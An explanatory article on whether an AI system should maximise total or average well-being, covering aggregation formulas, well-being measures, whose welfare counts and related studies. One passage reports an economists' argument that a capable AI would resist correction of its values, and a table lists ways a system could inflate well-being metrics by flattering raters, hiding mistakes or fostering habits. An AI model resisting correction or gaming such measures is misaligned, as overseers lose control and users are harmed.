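# Total or average well-being as the objective of an AI system

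## What a well-being objective is, and when total and average differ

A well-being objective is a score that ranks outcomes by how well the lives in them go. Most outcomes contain many lives, so the score has to combine many levels of well-being into one number. The two classic methods are to add the levels up or to take their average. Both rank outcomes the same way if the number of people is fixed, but when a decision changes that number, the total can rise while the average falls. Philosophers have argued about that case since the nineteenth century, and it has recently come up in papers on what an advanced AI system might maximise.

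Here, an AI system's "objective" means the quantity that developers build or train it to increase, or that it uses to rank its options. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the EU's AI Act, distinguish explicit from implicit objectives. A developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for instance as a cost function or a cumulative reward, while an implicit one has to be deduced from the system's behaviour or the assumptions behind it. The guidelines also distinguish the objective from the intended purpose. For example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its purpose is to help a department do its work, which also depends on many things besides the assistant.

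"Improve people's well-being" is a purpose in this sense. To get from there to something a program can calculate, a designer has to make three choices:

1. A well-being measure, the scale that puts a number on how well a life, or part of one, is going.
2. A scope, the set of individuals whose well-being enters the calculation.
3. An aggregation rule, the formula that turns their many levels into one score for the outcome.

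### Sidgwick's question

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick defines greatest happiness as the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. He recognises that this requires a measure on which every pleasure and pain can be compared with every other. Without one, he writes, trying to maximise the sum would be "a mathematical absurdity". He counts the happiness of every sentient being, including future ones.

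He then raises a point which, he says, had "never been formally noticed". People can influence how many people there will be. If a larger population would be less happy on average, should a utilitarian choose the larger population or the higher average?

Sidgwick thought that economists of the school of Malthus had assumed the aim was to maximize average happiness. He argued that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. He assumed that most people's lives contain more pleasure than pain, so additional people add happiness, and he weighed that gain against the happiness everyone else loses.

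Not everyone accepts Sidgwick's move to maximizing the product of population and average happiness. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism*, a blog post subtitled "it all went wrong with Sidgwick", sets the product passage beside his earlier definition of utilitarianism, which speaks of "all whose happiness is affected by the conduct". It is odd to say that an act affects the happiness of someone who would never exist without it. A reader who takes the definition to cover only people who will exist whether or not the act goes ahead can accept it and still reject the product. Sidgwick takes the goal to be happiness on the whole, with each person's happiness mattering as a part of that whole, and the product follows directly from his reading. The dispute is therefore partly about whose happiness counts.

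### The two formulas

Let an outcome contain $N$ individuals within the scope, and let $w_i$ be the well-being of individual $i$. Zero on the scale is the neutral level, above which a life is good for the one who lives it. Then

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad M = \frac{S}{N}.$$

An outcome is better on the total rule if total well-being, $S$, is higher, and better on the average rule if average well-being, $M$, is higher. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023), a chapter of an online textbook, compares a world of 100 people at level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Both totals are 1,000, so the two worlds are equally good on the total rule. The smaller world is better on the average rule because its average is 10, compared with 5 in the larger world.

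If options A and B contain the same number of individuals, $N$, then $M_A > M_B$ means $S_A/N > S_B/N$, and multiplying both sides by $N$ gives $S_A > S_B$. Dividing by $N$ proves the converse, so the sum and the mean rank such options identically, even if the options contain entirely different people. The rankings also agree under uncertainty about how well things will go, because the expected mean is the expected sum divided by the same $N$.

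Much of computer science relies, with little discussion, on the fact that total and average give the same ranking when the number of cases is fixed. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, points out that almost every experiment on search engines and recommender systems ranks the systems by average utility. The experimenters run all the systems on the same set of queries, so dropping the $1/N$ and using the sum would give the same ranking. The name of an objective doesn't show which formula is in use. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) defines "utilitarian social welfare" as a sum over types of user, with each type's expected utility weighted by its share of the population. The shares add up to one, so this is a mean. If 60% of users get 5 from an algorithm and 40% get 2, the score is 3.8, whether there are a thousand users or a million.

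To see what happens when $N$ changes, add one life at level $w$ and leave everyone else as they were. The total goes from $S$ to $S + w$, so it rises exactly when $w$ is above zero. The change in the mean is

$$\frac{S+w}{N+1} - \frac{S}{N} = \frac{Nw - S}{N(N+1)} = \frac{w - M}{N+1},$$

which is positive exactly when $w$ is above the existing mean. Take ten people at level 8 and add five more at various levels:

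| Level of the five added | Total (80 before) | Mean (8 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 8.67 |
| 8 | 120 | 8.00 |
| 6 | 110 | 7.33 |
| 0 | 80 | 5.33 |
| −2 | 70 | 4.67 |

The total and average rules disagree in the row where the five live at 6. Their lives are good and nobody else is worse off, but adding them raises the total from 80 to 110 and lowers the mean from 8 to 7.33. The same conflict arises if they live at any level between 0 and 8. The upper limit of that range depends on how well off the existing people are. If the same five, still at 6, join ten people who live at 4, the total rises from 40 to 70 and the mean also rises, from 4 to 4.67.

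The lower edge depends on where the zero is. Suppose the neutral level is 7 on the old scale. The ten original people are then at 1 and the five newcomers at −1, so adding the newcomers cuts the total from 10 to 5 and is now worse under the total rule. The mean still drops by two thirds of a point. A designer therefore needs to know which lives are worth living to rank choices that change the population by the total rule, but not to rank them by the average rule.

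The table also assumes that the newcomers affect nobody else. If their arrival lowers the original ten from 8 to 5 each, the total is 50 + 30 = 80, the same as before they came. Sidgwick had this kind of weighing in mind. Taken far enough, maximising his product of population size and average well-being can favour an enormous population of lives barely worth living. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) lists it as a problem for an AI system told to maximise total well-being.

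### Where the number changes for a machine

The textbook case in which total and average well-being differ is a population that changes size through births and deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes objectives that an AI system might maximise after taking over the economy. The "Benthamite" objective multiplies average utility at each moment by the size of the population, and the "Millian" objective leaves population size out. If the population grows by 1% a year, average utility a century from now gets about 2.7 times as much weight, relative to average utility today, under the Benthamite objective as under the Millian one. If the population stays the same size, the two objectives differ only by a constant factor and rank all outcomes the same way. Growiec and Prettner expect the outcomes to diverge most when the system can control the size of the population.

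Their average is taken at each moment and summed over time, whereas Chappell and his co-authors count everyone who ever lives as one population. The two methods can give very different results, so an instruction to use average well-being has to specify the period. If ten people live at 8 in one century and a thousand live at 4 in the next, the midpoint of the two centuries' averages is 6, but the average over all 1,010 lives is 4.04.

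Growiec and Prettner also allow objectives between the two, by raising population size to a power $\nu$ that runs from 0 (the average) to 1 (the total). *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, has a similar parameter, which also drops out when the population is constant. In the table's example, the score becomes $N^{\nu} M$, and adding the five people at level 6 raises it for any $\nu$ above about 0.21. Setting $\nu$ to one half, midway between the average and the total, therefore favors adding them, as the total rule does.

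Very few AI systems influence how many people are born. For most, the number of people counted changes because people enter or leave the group that the score covers. In an invented example, ten patients at a hospital need a liver, and there are enough organs for all of them. Eight would live 12 years after a transplant. The other two are frailer and would live 4 years with a transplant and 1 year without. If the hospital treats everybody, the patients live a total of 104 years, and survival after transplant averages 10.4 years. If it turns the two frail patients away, average survival after transplant rises to 12 years, but across all ten patients the total falls to 98 years and the average to 9.8.

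In this example, the average over all ten patients rises and falls with the total because the number of patients is fixed. Averaging causes problems when the hospital controls who is in the group. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review of how doctors select patients, reports that under the UK's liver transplant policy, the test of a national scheme is survival from the day a patient joins the waiting list, not from the day of the operation. This avoids part of the problem, though doctors still decide who joins the list.

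When a company loses users, their average well-being can rise while the total falls. Suppose 80 people each get 7 units of well-being from a service and 20 people each get 2. If the 20 cancel, the average among subscribers rises from 6 to 7 and the total falls from 600 to 560. Diaz similarly argues that when evaluating a system, a designer who cares about what users in general can expect but averages only over subscribers ignores the people the system served badly.

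In transport, the number of miles travelled often changes, so total injuries and average injuries per mile can move in opposite directions. If a fleet of self-driving taxis cuts injuries per mile by 20%, but cheap rides raise the miles travelled by 30%, total injuries rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Whether people are better off also depends on what the extra trips were worth to them, which neither injury figure includes.

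### Written formulas and trained goals

This applies most directly to systems with an explicit formula, such as planning software and allocation scores, where anyone can ask what is counted and for whom. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes one example, the UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor to predict how much longer each patient would survive with the transplant than without it. The choice between total and average may not matter for such a score. One liver goes to one patient and the waiting list is the same length whoever gets it, so both rules favour the same patient. The choice of what to measure matters more. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* contrasts expected life-years gained with the older MELD score, which tracks the risk of dying on the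 waiting list and doesn't account for survival after the operation.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also proposes an explicit formula, but for more general machines. A robot would act on a combined measure of individual humans' power, which is roughly their ability to reach their goals. The paper chooses how to combine these measures based on the incentives the rule would give the robot. A plain sum would let large gains for the powerful offset other people's losses, so the formula is strongly averse to inequality, and the weight on any one person's power shrinks to zero as that power grows without limit.

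Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict text and then adjust them, often using many people's judgements of which answers are better. This training typically minimises a mean error, but it averages over training examples, not people's lives. No line of the program contains $S$ or $M$. If a model, when asked, favours a larger, less happy population over a smaller, happier one, that is at most evidence of an implicit objective in the European Commission's sense, and a differently worded question might produce the opposite answer. An explicit objective can still arise when a planner asks a language model to write the code for a score and the model has to choose a denominator.

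Oversight is people's ability to inspect, correct and stop an AI system. Growiec and Prettner argue that a capable system would by default resist correction of its values, because any change looks bad by the values it is already maximising. Switching its objective between total and average well-being would be such a correction.

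## Choosing the measure of well-being

Total and average well-being both depend on each individual's level of well-being, $w_i$. To measure $w_i$, a designer needs a view of what makes a life go well and data that track it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and the choice of data is usually a compromise with what is already available.

### Three accounts, and the data each would need

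The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines well-being as what is good for someone in itself. Wealth doesn't qualify, because it is good only for what it leads to. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, as Derek Parfit did in 1984. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what you want. Objective list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, which may benefit people even if they don't enjoy or want them.

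An AI system that uses a hedonist measure of well-being would need records of how people feel from moment to moment, perhaps from an app that prompts them to report their feelings at random times of day. Jeremy Bentham valued an experience mainly by its intensity and duration. Multiplying intensity by duration and adding the results gives a total of 2 for two hours at +3 followed by one hour at −4.

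The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a thought experiment that challenges measuring well-being by adding up pleasure over a lifetime. A soul in heaven chooses between eighty years as a fulfilled human and life as an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 100,000 units of pleasure and the oyster gets one unit a year, the oyster's total is higher after 100,001 years. Many people say they would still choose the human life, however long the oyster lived. The problem has the same structure as the repugnant conclusion, but it adds up years within a life instead of people in a population.

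Another objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that the machine exists. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. A system that maximised pleasure would plug everyone in if the experiences were good enough. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, which would explain why the machine repels us even if pleasure is all that matters. The encyclopedia entry treats the dispute as open and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case.

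Desire theories avoid the experience machine objection, since a person who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by hallucinating that she wrote one. Economists adopted them for the more practical reason that they could observe people's choices but not their pleasure. Software has plenty of data on people's choices, so the standard objections to desire theories matter a good deal for AI systems.

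Parfit imagined a free, unlimited drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more of it every morning. If a score simply adds up satisfied desires, it rises every day the addict takes the drug. A desire theorist can answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict. But those desires can be uninformed. A young monk raised in a monastery may choose to stay there over working as a cook or a gardener outside. If he has no idea what either job is like, his choice is weak evidence that staying is best for him. The usual fix is to count what he would want if he were fully informed, which a log of his actual choices doesn't contain. Even this version has trouble with John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers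 accept that this would be the best life for her.

An objective list would give an AI system several indicators to track, such as health records, school results and hours spent with friends. Somebody has to choose how to weight them, because the weights can't be derived from the data. Critics call such lists élitist. One answer is a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them. Another is to put autonomy on the list. The encyclopedia entry adds that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold a very élitist theory and still oppose all interference in other people's lives. A designer could likewise use the list to score well-being and separately prohibit the system from interfering in people's lives.

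The families are less distinct than this suggests. If a pleasure is just an experience that someone wants to continue, hedonism and desire theory are hard to tell apart. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against Parfit's whole scheme and proposes a broader one.

### Four measures and how to inflate them

The measures that designers can collect in bulk don't neatly match any of these theories. A system can also raise its score on each measure while people's lives stay the same or get worse.

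| Measure | What it captures | How a system can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | A person's own verdict on their life | Ask at flattering moments, or lower people's expectations |
| Life-satisfaction years | The same verdict, multiplied by time | The same, or prolong lives that are bad for those living them |
| Preference ratings | Which of two outputs a rater likes better | Flatter raters, or hide mistakes they can't spot |
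| Engagement | Time spent, clicks and return visits | Create habits, or make it hard to leave |

Measuring life satisfaction lets people judge for themselves what matters in their lives. Psychologists who study happiness often rely on self-reports of this kind, though Martin Seligman, a leader of the field, prefers a list: positive emotion, engagement (absorption in what one is doing), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. But self-reports depend on people's standards as well as on how their lives are going, so somebody who has stopped hoping for much may give the same rating as somebody who is thriving.

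The well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. It is modelled on the quality-adjusted life year used in healthcare. If a service raises the life satisfaction of 200 people from 6 to 6.5 for two years, it produces 200 × 0.5 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs. The calculation treats a step from 2 to 3 as worth as much as a step from 8 to 9. The order of the years doesn't affect the total either, so three years at 4, 6 and 8 score the same as three years at 8, 6 and 4, although some philosophers think a life that improves is better than one that declines.

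To turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into a training signal for a language model, developers fit a score $r$ to each answer, commonly so that

$$P(\text{rater picks } a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point more than its rival wins about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, and the ratings don't determine which score should count as zero. Raters also judge only the answer, after reading it for perhaps a minute, and may like a piece of advice without ever finding out how it would have affected the life of someone who followed it.

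Engagement is some evidence of well-being, since people seldom return to a service that does nothing for them. But it is a misleading measure when the system can create the desire that it then satisfies, as Parfit's drug does. Suppose an app's users spend 30 minutes a day on it and get one unit of well-being from that. A redesign then starts the next video automatically, which raises their time on the app by 50%, to 45 minutes. The extra time cuts into their sleep, so their well-being from the app falls by 40%, to 0.6 units.

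### What each rule demands of the scale

A measure that tracks people's lives fairly well can still be unfit for one of the two rules. Suppose a designer replaces everybody's level $w$ with $aw + b$, where $a$ is positive, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. For an outcome with $N$ people, the total and the mean become

$$S' = aS + bN \qquad \text{and} \qquad M' = aM + b.$$

Adding a constant $b$ to everyone's well-being raises the average by $b$ in every population, but raises the total by $bN$, where $N$ is the population's size. Moving the zero point of the scale can therefore change how the total rule ranks populations of different sizes, but not how the average rule ranks them.

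If the neutral level turns out to be 2 on the original scale, everyone's score drops by 2, so ten people at 8 move to 6 and a hundred people at 1 move to −1.

| | Ten people | A hundred people |
|---|---|---|
| Total, neutral level at 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Total, neutral level at 2 | 60 | −100 |
| Average, neutral level at 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Average, neutral level at 2 | 6 | −1 |

The total rule ranks the hundred above the ten before the two-point shift and below them after it, while the average rule ranks the ten higher both times. A much smaller shift also reverses the total rule's ranking. With the neutral level at $c$, the totals are $10(8-c)$ for the ten and $100(1-c)$ for the hundred, which are equal at $c = 2/9$. Misplacing the zero by a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale is therefore enough to get this choice wrong.

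It is not obvious how a designer would locate the neutral level that precisely. Hedonism defines it as the point where pleasure and pain balance. On a life-satisfaction scale, 0 usually means "not at all satisfied" and 5 is the midpoint, but neither has to be the point at which a life stops being good for the person living it. Most philosophers allow for negative well-being. The encyclopedia's example is someone in terrible and permanent agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. If a designer adds up raw answers from 0 to 10, no life can lower the total.

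The average rule also needs a neutral level if each person's score is a sum over years and the options affect how long people live. For example, one programme gives ten people an extra year of life at level 4, and another raises thirty different people by one point for a year. The second produces 30 WELLBYs. The first produces 40 if the neutral level is 0, but only 20 if it is 2. The same forty people exist either way, so the total and the average over persons give the same ranking, with the first programme ahead if the neutral level is below 1 and the second ahead if it is above 1.

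Both the total and the average rule require units of well-being that are comparable between people. If one person uses the whole range from 0 to 10 to describe the same ups and downs that another describes with answers from 4 to 6, both rules count the first person's gains five times as heavily. Comparable units are enough when every option contains the same people. If Ann always reports two points too high, for example, she raises every option's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. When the options contain different people, her habit can change the ranking, so both rules also require an answer of 7 to mean the same level of well-being from everyone.

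### Squeezing everyone into 0 to 1

None of the four measures guarantees comparable units, so one proposal is to impose them. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) revisits a theoretical AI agent he designed in 2012. Before acting, the agent learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person's preferences. It then presents possible futures to the modelled people, asks them to rate each between 0 and 1, and maximises the sum of the ratings. Hibbard argues that the fixed range provides "a sort of normalization".

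If everyone uses the full range, person $i$'s rating is

$$u_i = \frac{w_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i},$$

where $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are that person's worst and best levels among the options. The denominator is what the person has at stake, and the formula divides it out. Suppose a city can pay for Ann's medical treatment or for a faster bus that Ben and Cal take to work, and that it somehow knows everyone's true level on a shared scale.

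| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, true levels | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Bus, true levels | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Treatment, squeezed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bus, squeezed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing the bus would lose Ann eight points and gain the other two people one point each. After rescaling, each of Ann's points counts an eighth as much as one of theirs, so her loss counts as one point against their combined gain of two, and the bus is chosen.

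Hibbard also wants to give extra weight to dissatisfied people, so he passes the ratings through a function that rises ever more slowly. With a square root, for instance, going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13 to the score, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.05. This doesn't help Ann, because every rating in the example is 0 or 1. For any increasing function $f$, the treatment scores $f(1) + 2f(0)$ and the bus still scores higher, at $2f(1) + f(0)$. By that stage the system no longer has the information that Ann's 0 is far worse than Ben's.

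The case for squeezing is that it limits how much one person can sway the result, whether by claiming enormous gains or by being a super-beneficiary, who really does gain far more than others from the same resources. This limit may be useful if people can easily exaggerate their reports, but it is a poor choice if the differences in what people have at stake are large and visible, as they often are in medicine. Hibbard calls his own treatment of utility values "a hack" and adds that there seem to be no good theoretical answers.

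A squeezed scale also has the wrong zero for the total rule, because it assigns 0 to a person's worst option, however good or bad that option is. If the scale were used to score each life in a growing population, an extra life could never make an outcome worse. Hibbard's agent avoids this problem at any given moment by consulting only models of people alive at that moment, so every future it compares gets the same number of ratings.

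### When cost stood in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US health systems used to pick patients with complex conditions for programmes offering more attention from nurses and more appointments. At the study hospital, the software gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

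The score was a forecast of the patient's medical costs. Cost is a convenient stand-in for need because many data sets already contain it and nobody has to clean the data, as Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

The score predicted cost well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. The software didn't use race as an input, but it predicted lower costs for these patients, and the hospital treated lower predicted costs as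 a sign of better health. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. With the number of places fixed, switching between total and average benefit would have made no difference, but changing the measure nearly doubled Black patients' share of the places.

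The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

In a letter dated 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum supplied the software, to show that the software wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes their complaint that relying on past spending favours White patients, who have had better access to care. UnitedHealth replied, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which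 is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the problem was that the model had been designed to predict cost.

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that, in their work with dozens of organisations, choosing the wrong target for a model was far more common than choosing the right one but predicting it inaccurately for some groups. Their evidence is consulting experience rather than a survey, but their explanation is convincing. Routine checks compare a model's predictions with the thing it was built to predict, so a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing passes. To catch this mistake, somebody has to write down what an ideal model would predict and test the model against that.

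Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that an extra input can improve a model's forecast of a proxy and worsen its forecast of the real outcome. This happens when, among people whose other inputs are the same, the extra input is correlated positively with the proxy and negatively with the outcome. For example, two patients might have identical past medical bills, but one lives next door to a specialist clinic. She probably ran up those bills with less illness, so she is likely to be the healthier of the two. She will probably also cost more next year, because she still lives near the clinic. Adding her address to a model trained to predict costs therefore improves its forecast of her costs but worsens its forecast of her medical needs.

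Researchers have since looked for ways to detect the error with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests the AEquity method on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that it can identify the least biased of three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method still depends on someone including a good target among the candidates.

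US law now covers such software too. A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Healthcare organisations had to make reasonable efforts to identify such tools by 1 May 2025, although the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the government's enforcement plans as unclear. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025. In June 2026 HHS, the US health department, said it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination by race, age and disability. Under the rule, whoever builds or buys a tool still has to decide what it should predict.

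## Deciding who counts

Once a designer has a scale for well-being, somebody has to decide whose well-being to count. The candidates are the system's users, other people it affects, future people, animals and, if any of them are sentient, AI systems. Including a group of $n$ individuals with average well-being $g$ adds $ng$ to the total and moves the average towards $g$. When every option contains the same number of individuals, including the group changes the ranking of the options only if some are better for the group than others. When the numbers differ, the ranking by average well-being also depends on individuals whom none of the options affects, including the dead.

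### Users and everybody else affected

Two reasons to count only users are that the company can find out how they are doing and that people generally want a helper to be on their side. An assistant that gave strangers equal weight might refuse to polish a job application because another candidate needed the job more. However, counting only users leaves harm to outsiders out of the score.

Korinek and Balwit (2022) draw on welfare economics in *Aligned with Whom?* to describe this as a gap between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals match those of its operator, their word for whoever creates, runs and controls it. Social alignment takes into account the welfare of everyone affected. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation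 system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it has sharply increased political polarisation, and changes nothing. The system does what he wants, so it is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Externalities can also harm users, for instance when a system tricks customers into buying something.

Suppose a home-rental service raises the well-being of each of its 1,000 users by two units, and the noise lowers that of each of 4,000 neighbours by one unit. Among users, the total rises by 2,000 and the mean by 2. If the designer also counts the neighbours, the total falls by 2,000 and the mean by 0.4. The total and the mean agree that the service does net harm because the same 5,000 people exist with or without it. If the designer also counts the city's other 995,000 residents, who are unaffected, the total still falls by 2,000 but the mean falls by only 0.002. The service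 is still worse than no service by either measure, but a company that investigates only average losses above 0.1 would now miss the problem.

In Korinek and Balwit's benchmark case, society has a complete ranking of outcomes and runs the AI system itself, so social alignment is the same as direct alignment. Adding up everyone's utility is one way to get such a ranking. The aim is to weigh externalities rather than eliminate them, so a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having. In practice people disagree, so the paper uses a partial ranking made up of comparisons that nearly everyone accepts, such as that saving lives is good. A system is then socially aligned if its choices don't contradict that ranking.

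This standard is less demanding than maximising a sum or a mean over everyone, and it can lead to a different judgement. If one company's AI takes customers from a rival, the sum includes the rival's loss. Korinek and Balwit would still call the system aligned with society, because society's norms permit competition. They also expect agreement to shrink as the group grows from a company to a country to the world, so a system aligned with a larger group would have fewer instructions to follow.

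Counting only users' well-being is most defensible where the law already protects outsiders. But the law can lag behind technology. For example, limits on mass surveillance were hardly necessary when watching people took a lot of labour, but AI has greatly reduced the labour needed.

### Future people

The basic case for counting future people is that a pain will hurt as much in a hundred years as it does now. But nobody can ask future people how they are doing, and there could be so many of them that they outweigh everyone alive. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) describes a choice involving ten billion people at well-being level 1. One option raises them all to 2. Another leaves them at 1 and creates $n$ new people at 1.5. Under the total rule, creating the new people is better once $n$ passes about 6.7 billion. Under the average rule, raising everyone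 to 2 is always better, because the mean in the second option stays below 1.5. Averaging therefore looks like a way to count future people without letting their number alone decide the outcome.

Another way is to count only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever the system does. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. They build on the intuition that what is bad must be bad for someone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces to Parfit. For example, if a couple decide against having a child, no child misses out. A designer who takes this approach also doesn't need to choose between the total and average rules, because the people counted are the same in every option and the two rules agree when the population is fixed.

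Deciding who counts is difficult because large decisions change who is born. If your parents had conceived a month later, someone else would exist instead of you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence. A policy that changes where people live and work also changes who has children with whom and when, so after a few generations the population will consist almost entirely of people who would not otherwise have existed.

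Suppose an AI system plans a region's use of groundwater. If the region depletes the water, the 1,000 people alive now each have a well-being of 7, and 5,000 people born later each have 3. If the region conserves it, the present 1,000 each have 6, and a different 5,000 people born later each have 7. A person-affecting score counts only the present residents, so depletion scores higher. On this view, the later people at 3 have no complaint, because their lives are good and they would otherwise never have existed. Conservation scores higher on both total well-being (41,000 to 22,000) and average well-being (6.83 to 3.67).

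*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) recounts Parfit's own, smaller example. A woman can have a child now, whose life will be fairly difficult but still worth living, or she can wait, with little sacrifice, and have a different child with a much better life. It seems wrong not to wait, but having the first child is worse for nobody.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. One is to accept that such acts aren't wrong. Another is that an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone, which gives up the person-affecting intuition. A third is that an act can wrong or harm people without making them worse off. This third response may explain why the groundwater decision is objectionable, but a score that compares people's levels of well-being can't register such a wrong or harm.

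The strict view also gives no weight to creating people whose lives are nothing but misery, because their existence depends on the choice. Some philosophers therefore adopt the Asymmetry, the view that nobody is obliged to create good lives but everybody is forbidden to create bad ones. Who would exist anyway also depends on the list of options, which is awkward for a system that writes its own. If the planner adds an option in which a new town is never built, everyone who would have been born there drops out of the scope, even when the planner is comparing two plans under which they would all be born.

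### Animals

Sidgwick counted every sentient being, so his sum includes animals. The objections to including them are mostly practical. Animals can't report how satisfied they are, it is unclear how to compare a hen's well-being with a person's, and there are so many animals that they would dominate the calculation.

Suppose a planning system must recommend how a town of 1,000 people should use a field. With a sports ground, each resident would have a well-being of 6, and no animals would live on the field. With a wetland, each resident would have a well-being of 5.5, and the field would support 9,000 small animals with a well-being of 0.5 each, meaning their lives would be barely good.

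| | Sports ground | Wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Total, people only | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Mean, people only | 6 | 5.5 |
| Total, with animals | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Mean, with animals | 6 | 1 |

If only people count, both rules favour the sports ground. Including the animals raises the wetland's total from 5,500 to 10,000 and lowers its mean from 5.5 to 1. The total rule then favours the wetland, and the average rule favours the sports ground by a much wider margin.

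A designer could compromise by counting each animal as a fraction of a person. At one tenth, the wetland's total is 5,950 and the sports ground again has the higher total. The totals are equal at a weight of one ninth, but there is no agreed way to choose the weight. Tarsney and Thomas note that humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, so weighting by neuron count would give a mouse a weight of about 0.00035. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has used 0.02 as an illustration, nearly 60 times as much. Such weights also conflict with the ideal of giving everyone's interests equal consideration. If the well-being scale already gives mice low levels because they feel less, a weight based on their brains may discount them twice for the same reason.

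Language models have no explicit weight for animals, but researchers have begun to test how the models treat them. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models each drive two tractors in a farming game. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually used 2 units of a plentiful supply. When the models were told in a briefing that their score would partly depend on their morality, five of the six that reason before answering killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that briefing, all six killed more than 84%. Adding four lines about how the tractor works to the morality briefing raised the share killed from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5. Adding filler of the same length made no difference.

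The game is artificial, the models are told that running over an animal carries no penalty, and most of the team works for an animal-compassion group. The 84% figure is weak evidence of what a model would do with a real tractor. The comparison between briefings is better evidence, and it suggests that a few lines of the prompt largely determined whether the models took animals into account. All nine models also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which the team interprets as concern for the farmer's property.

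*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test in which ten models were asked to book outings. For example, a model could book a bullfight or a flamenco show for a user who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Picking at random would avoid animal exploitation 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided it 19% of the time. When the system prompt said the travel company cared about animals, among other things, the models' scores rose by an average of 48 percentage points.

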